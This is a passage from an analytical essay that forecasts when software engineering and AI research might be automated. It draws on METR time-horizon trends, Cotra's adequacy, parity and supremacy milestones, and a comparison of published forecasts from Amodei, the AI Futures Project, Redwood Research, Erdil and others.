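A doubling of progress would mean that individual researchers had sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more computing power in training and because researchers find better methods, and faster researchers help only with the methods. Finding methods also takes computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally in a standard economic model, then making researchers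 L times as fast speeds up the discovery of methods by only √L. With a as the share of earlier progress that came from better methods,

overall speed-up = (1 − a) + a × √L

If a is one half, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve three times as fast and researchers to work nine times as fast. If a is two thirds, researchers need to work just over six times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

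By the same formula, a fourfold gain for researchers, as in the March 2026 poll, would speed up overall progress by 50% to 67%. Amodei's estimate of 15% to 20%, also from early 2026, would require researchers to be only 1.5 to 2 times as fast, if he meant overall progress. Mythos Preview may explain part of the difference. But the poll is probably less reliable than Amodei's estimate, because METR's first trial found that developers could mistake a slowdown for a speed-up.

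### Whether agents crossed a threshold in late 2025

Defenders of the threshold picture say coding agents crossed a threshold when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. If they are right, measures of ability should rise smoothly through that month, while measures of usefulness should turn sharply upward.

Time horizons have grown smoothly through the supposed threshold. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's update from early 2026, estimates that they grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Kinniment and colleagues also put the current pace at about tenfold. The pace increased before the threshold and hardly changed afterwards.

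Anthropic's capability index has grown roughly twice as fast since October 2025, but without a sudden jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that public models alone could suggest an unchanged pace with a single step up at Mythos Preview, months after November. Adding the models that Anthropic used internally makes the acceleration look continuous. The evidence therefore mostly supports smooth growth in ability, with some doubt about how fast it is.

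Usefulness changed more quickly, at least inside Anthropic. Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks rose from 26% in about November 2025 to 76% in May 2026, a gain of 2.2 in log-odds. With GPT-5's success–duration slope of 1.9 and horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the expected gain over six months is about 0.95, which would raise the rate from 26% to only 48%. Part of the difference could come from staff learning what to ask for or choosing different tasks, but the gap suggests that usefulness can grow faster than the horizon predicts. Cherny also last wrote code by hand in about November.

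Other signs of usefulness began to change before November. The amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Developers in a METR trial that began in August 2025 were already turning down work they would have to do without AI. November was therefore part of a steep rise lasting a year or more, and there is little to mark it as a turning point.

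Revenue is a broader measure of adoption. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This acceleration need not mean that a threshold is near, because combined growth can speed up while each company grows at a constant rate. If one company has revenue of 9 that triples every year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of it each year. Todd finds roughly this pattern, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

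The turn is hard to find outside the AI companies. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Chen and Stratton saw no clear rise in finished software by March, partly because of the review bottleneck. How fast the agents' usefulness rises relative to their ability therefore depends on who is using them. Usefulness rose faster than ability for Anthropic's engineers, but had so far risen more slowly for ordinary firms.

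These figures nearly all concern coding and AI research, so they don't show whether different domains advance together. A sudden change confined to coding is compatible with both pictures. The evidence would favor the threshold picture only if law, accounting and other office work had also begun improving faster at about the same time.

### The case that coding isn't solved

Many engineers reject the idea that AI has solved coding, and their best argument would hold even if AI's code had no bugs. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that writing code was never the main expense. Most of the cost comes from keeping a program reliable, secure and easy to change while large numbers of people use it. In finance, medicine or aviation, where a mistake can lose money or kill people, somebody must also be accountable for it. That person has to be human, because an AI can't pay a fine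 or go to prison. People can't take responsibility for a system they don't understand, and understanding it takes time even when AI writes the code quickly.

This argument is strong because it would still apply if agents wrote better code. Even if they made half as many mistakes, a bank would need someone who could explain why a payment had failed and what else the fault might have affected. Anthropic's experience supports this. Claude now reviews every change to the company's code, and Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is very useful, but someone else would still have had to find the other two thirds.

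But a head of engineering already answers for code written by hundreds of people and has read very little of it. They rely on tests, on limits to how far a failure can spread, and on knowing whose work they can trust. Ewerlöf accepts much of this, since he lists containment and quick detection of errors among what reduces how much an engineer has to understand. Companies could use the same methods with agents, although an agent's mistakes are harder to anticipate than a familiar colleague's.

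He is less convincing when he claims that coding will be among the last kinds of work that language models take over, because faulty logic makes programs fail. Those failures also give models quick feedback, which helped them improve at coding so early.

Ewerlöf thinks some programs need more care than others. He says people can already skip reading the code of personal tools, prototypes and throwaway scripts whose results they can check. If he is right, engineers who maintain payment systems will keep their jobs long after those who build prototypes have lost theirs.

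## When software work would be automated under each picture

Software work might count as automated once agents can just manage to keep a project going without people, or only once human involvement would hinder them. These two points could be years apart, so forecasters need to say which one they are predicting.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines three milestones by asking what would happen to a field's output if everyone in it stopped working. AI reaches adequacy when output would first stay above zero without the people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise without the people. The table uses invented numbers for a software company that produces 100 units with both people and AI.

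| Milestone | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 45 | 40 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors still need farmers, even though they raise yields enormously. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person can't improve on a chess engine's moves. Cotra wrote earlier in 2026 that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because agents left alone would get hopelessly stuck within weeks. She expects that nobody will notice when it does, since no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

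A common milestone for coding is parity. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that a leading company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and all its software engineers. The company might still produce far more with both. Amodei's third stage, where AI does 90% of end-to-end software tasks, could fall short even of adequacy, because work would stop without people if the other 10% includes something essential, such as deciding what to build.

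### Ability and adoption

All three milestones concern what AI could do, but companies may take years to use those abilities. Amodei described two fast exponentials to Patel, one for the models' ability and a later one for their spread through the economy. Claude Code is very easy to set up, but he said startups adopt it many months before a large food company does, because lawyers there have to approve it and someone has to arrange access for thousands of staff.

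Patel replied that diffusion is "cope", an excuse for things the models can't do. An AI can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share what they know. A company that likes one copy can hire more of the same, without the risk of hiring a stranger. Yet companies go to the trouble of hiring people, and pay them more than $50 trillion in wages.

Anthropic is a good place to test whether AI's ability or its adoption limits automation, because its staff have the best models and few obstacles to using them. The company still estimates that Claude leads only 26% of its research and development, so ability must be the main limit there. Ordinary firms face both limits. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks, while AI's economic effects remained muted. Slow adoption could explain part of that gap,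 but Epoch AI also says the benchmark leaves out some of what makes jobs hard.

### Dates from the time horizon

The calculation here starts from the latest figures from Kinniment and colleagues, a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months. If that pace continues,

months to wait = 3.6 × log₂(required 50% horizon / 27 hours)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current horizon. That is 2.6 doublings, which take nine and a half months, so agents would complete half of all month-long tasks by September 2027. If failures occur at a constant rate, 99% success on month-long tasks requires a 50% horizon of about 11,500 hours, or nearly six working years. The last column replaces the constant-rate assumption with GPT-5's success–duration slope of 1.9.

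| Success on month-long tasks | Constant failure rate | GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| 80% | March 2028 | May 2028 |
| 90% | June 2028 | October 2028 |
| 99% | July 2029 | February 2030 |
| 99.9% | July 2030 | April 2031 |

The lower rows extend both formulas far beyond what METR has measured, so they are rough guesses, but they show how two people who accept the same trend can disagree by two years or more. On the domain-by-domain picture, an agent that succeeds 50% to 80% of the time is already useful for work with good tests, because the tests expose most failures for an engineer to deal with. That points to late 2027 or early 2028. On the threshold picture, companies hand over little until they can stop checking the agent's work. If that takes 99% success, the date is mid-2029 at the earliest.

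METR's horizon covers tasks with checkable answers, but much of engineering doesn't have them. Suppose the horizon for judgment-heavy work, such as designing a system that others will have to maintain, is 16 times shorter, at about an hour and 40 minutes. Nobody has measured this factor, so it is only an illustration. If this horizon doubles as fast as METR's, it is four doublings, or 14 months, behind. Agents would then succeed at half of month-long design tasks in November 2028 and at 99% of them in September 2030.

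If the horizon for judgment doubles half as fast as the horizon for checkable work, the gap between them widens from 16-fold to about 50-fold within a year. Agents would then reach 50% success on month-long design tasks in November 2030, more than three years after they reach it on checkable work, and 99% in July 2034.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, using the constant failure rate throughout.

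| Assumption | 50% of month-long tasks | 99% of month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As above | September 2027 | July 2029 |
| Today's true horizon is 2.3 times longer | April 2027 | February 2029 |
| Today's true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | January 2028 | November 2029 |
| Horizons double every 7 months | June 2028 | December 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | September 2028 |
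| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | September 2027 | October 2030 |
| Judgment-heavy work, growing half as fast | November 2030 | July 2034 |

Slow growth in judgment delays the dates most, by three to five years. A gradual change in the doubling time moves the 99% date by 10 to 15 months but hardly moves the 50% date, which is only 2.6 doublings away. If the current horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the effect ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error in the human times, either date moves by four to five months.

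The choice of tasks matters about as much. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February on METR's older tasks. At the current pace, horizons on those tasks would have reached about 75 hours by November, nearly three times the figure METR measured on its new, harder tasks. Starting from 75 hours would bring every date forward by about five months.

Forecasters disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up. One reason to expect it, according to Cotra, is that long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project splits fairly well into pieces, and a team would nearly always split a project that takes several years of work. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide projects of any length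 among the others.

Cotra thinks splitting a long project into short pieces probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself be a two-month task. Reliability also matters more when the work is divided. A 2,000-hour project contains 25 pieces of 80 hours each. If agents succeed at 80% of the pieces, the chance that all 25 are right is 0.4%. If they succeed at 99%, it is 78%. The managers would need good ways to find the faulty pieces, so the argument for dividing the work is strongest for projects with thorough tests.

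Doublings could also come faster if AI speeds up AI research. The 3.6-month figure already includes whatever help AI gives now, so only a further speed-up would change the dates. If progress became twice as fast at the start of 2028, the 50% date would not change, but the 99% date would move from July 2029 to October 2028.

If slower growth in computing power returned the doubling time to seven months at the start of 2028, the 99% date would slip to December 2030. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI's own contribution made up for it.

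The causes of the recent acceleration therefore matter. METR attributes most of it to AI and little to faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks computing power for experiments is another likely cause. If he is right, part of the acceleration depends on buying more chips and would fade when companies can no longer increase their spending so quickly.

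### What forecasters expect

The forecasts below range from 2027 to 2040, partly because they are for different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the most aggressive forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a more cautious one. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several others, including Patel's. The researcher Ege Erdil gave the latest date in a debate that Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

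| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | AI does coding from end to end | one to two years |
| Kokotajlo | spring 2026 | Automated Coder | median of mid-2028 |
| Cotra | 2026 | parity in AI research | about four years |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | full automation of AI research and development | just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers worth more than the best human team without AI | probably during 2027 |
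| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | median of 2040 |

Amodei's forecast assumes that AI becomes competent in different domains at different times, starting with verifiable work such as coding. His window, February 2027 to February 2028, includes the calculated date for 50% success on month-long tasks but ends more than a year before the date for 99% success. The forecast therefore fits METR's trend if engineers are still there to catch failures, but it is too early if "end to end" means that nobody checks the work.

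Redwood Research expects a much larger gap between domains. By the end of 2026, it expects a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. A working year is 74 times METR's 27 hours, or about 22 months of progress at the current pace. But Redwood gives less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate its own research within the following two years, up from its earlier estimate of about 15%. These forecasts are consistent only if performance on easily verified work is a poor predictor of performance on other work.

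The AI Futures Project's earlier model was closer to a threshold model. It used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power and algorithmic progress an Automated Coder would need. But in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows how long a horizon is needed, or even whether any finite horizon is enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. For example, engineers who work three times as fast with AI have gained twice their original speed. If that gain doubled every six months, they would be 5 times as fast as without AI after six months, 9 times after a year and 17 times after 18 months.

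The group's November forecast depends mostly on AI speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They had thought this very unlikely so soon. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, it had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the median one, AI researchers become worth more than the best human team in February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. A simpler method, linear extrapolation of research taste (roughly, the skill of choosing good experiments), gave July or September 2027. Another, extending workers' reports of their own speed-up, gave mid-2028.

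Several of these methods depend on the same METR assessment or on Anthropic's own reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR gave a wide range for the speed-up and says that much of the confidential evidence has several plausible interpretations. The February 2027 date also comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. If events resemble those runs, the model may be wrong in ways that affect its later dates too. Lifland and colleagues have not settled why its predictions missed.

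Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but objects to the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. Many people who expect slow progress think this step depends on collecting data in other fields, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about it. Their view extends the domain-by-domain picture to AI that excels at AI research, which would still need data from other fields to excel in them. The objection casts more doubt on the forecast for all white-collar work than on the one for AI research, which is closer to software engineering.

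Patel's and Cotra's forecasts are closest to the picture in which a bottleneck is removed. Patel expects AI research to supply the missing ability to learn on the job. Cotra expects AI to go from parity to supremacy in research within about a year, and expects the resulting systems to learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need. Both expect progress domain by domain until AI can do AI research, after which the other domains follow quickly.

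Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will set off an intelligence explosion and surpass every human expert before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040. Requiring more reliability can't explain a date that late, because at the current pace AI would reach even 99.9% success on month-long checkable tasks by 2031. For full automation to take until 2040, AI would have to improve much more slowly at some essential kind of work, or something outside software would have to hold it back. Full automation also requires much more than replacing engineers, so software work could be automated long before his median.

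### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that AI models would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. At the time, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if METR could still measure it.

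METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast she abandoned. This shows how much a forecast can depend on which tasks the evaluators happen to use. It doesn't prove she was right the first time, because the newer tasks are harder and the figure covers only public models.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have checked their scenario *AI 2027*, which described how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that its quantitative measures were advancing, on average, at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, something due in 24 months takes 37. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. In November, however, the group calculated that AI's speedup of research, the measure that matters most to the scenario's conclusion, was five months ahead of the scenario.

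Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Over 18 months, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast, which was among the bolder ones, was that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they had already reached 94% by September.

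Most of these surprises concern benchmarks and revenue. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code concerned how people work. He gave it six months at most, but after 14 months it had probably still not come true for Anthropic as a whole. If end-to-end coding also took at least 2.3 times its two-year limit, it would arrive in late 2030 or later. One miss is weak evidence for such a correction, but it is a reason not to shorten every forecast just because people underestimated progress on benchmarks.

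### Warning time and the order of tasks

If competence arrives domain by domain, agents would take over checkable work first. Judgment-heavy work would follow 14 months later if agents improve at it equally fast, or more than three years later if they improve at it half as fast. Engineers who design systems would be warned by job losses among those who translate old programs into new languages, and would have that long to prepare.

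On the threshold picture, employment gives little warning of automation because companies keep their engineers until they can stop checking the agents' work. The agents' success rates give more warning. With a constant failure rate and the current doubling time, agents go from 50% to 99% success on month-long tasks in 22 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, this takes 13 months. A company would have to measure the agents' success on its own work to notice the change, because published benchmarks leave out much of what its engineers do.

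Engineers could get even less warning if AI learns one essential skill last, such as deciding what to build, because the final improvement in judgment would remove the limit all at once. They would have seen AI improve at the rest of their work for years, but might have taken their continued employment as evidence that AI couldn't replace them.

The order in which tasks would be automated also differs. If ease of checking matters most, agents would take over a month-long rewrite before an hour-long design decision, because they can check the new program against the old one. Performance improvements, which a computer can time, and bugs that a test can reproduce would come next. New features would come later because somebody has to decide how they should behave, and deciding what product to build would come last.

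If general reliability matters most, the order in which agents take over tasks depends on how long the tasks are and how much harm a mistake could do. Agents would take over hour-long design decisions at about the same time as hour-long bug fixes, and month-long rewrites much later. Among tasks of the same length, work on prototypes and internal tools would come before work on payment systems, where a single mistake can be expensive. An engineer who makes small design choices all day would be among the first to lose work, but among the last if competence arrives domain by domain.
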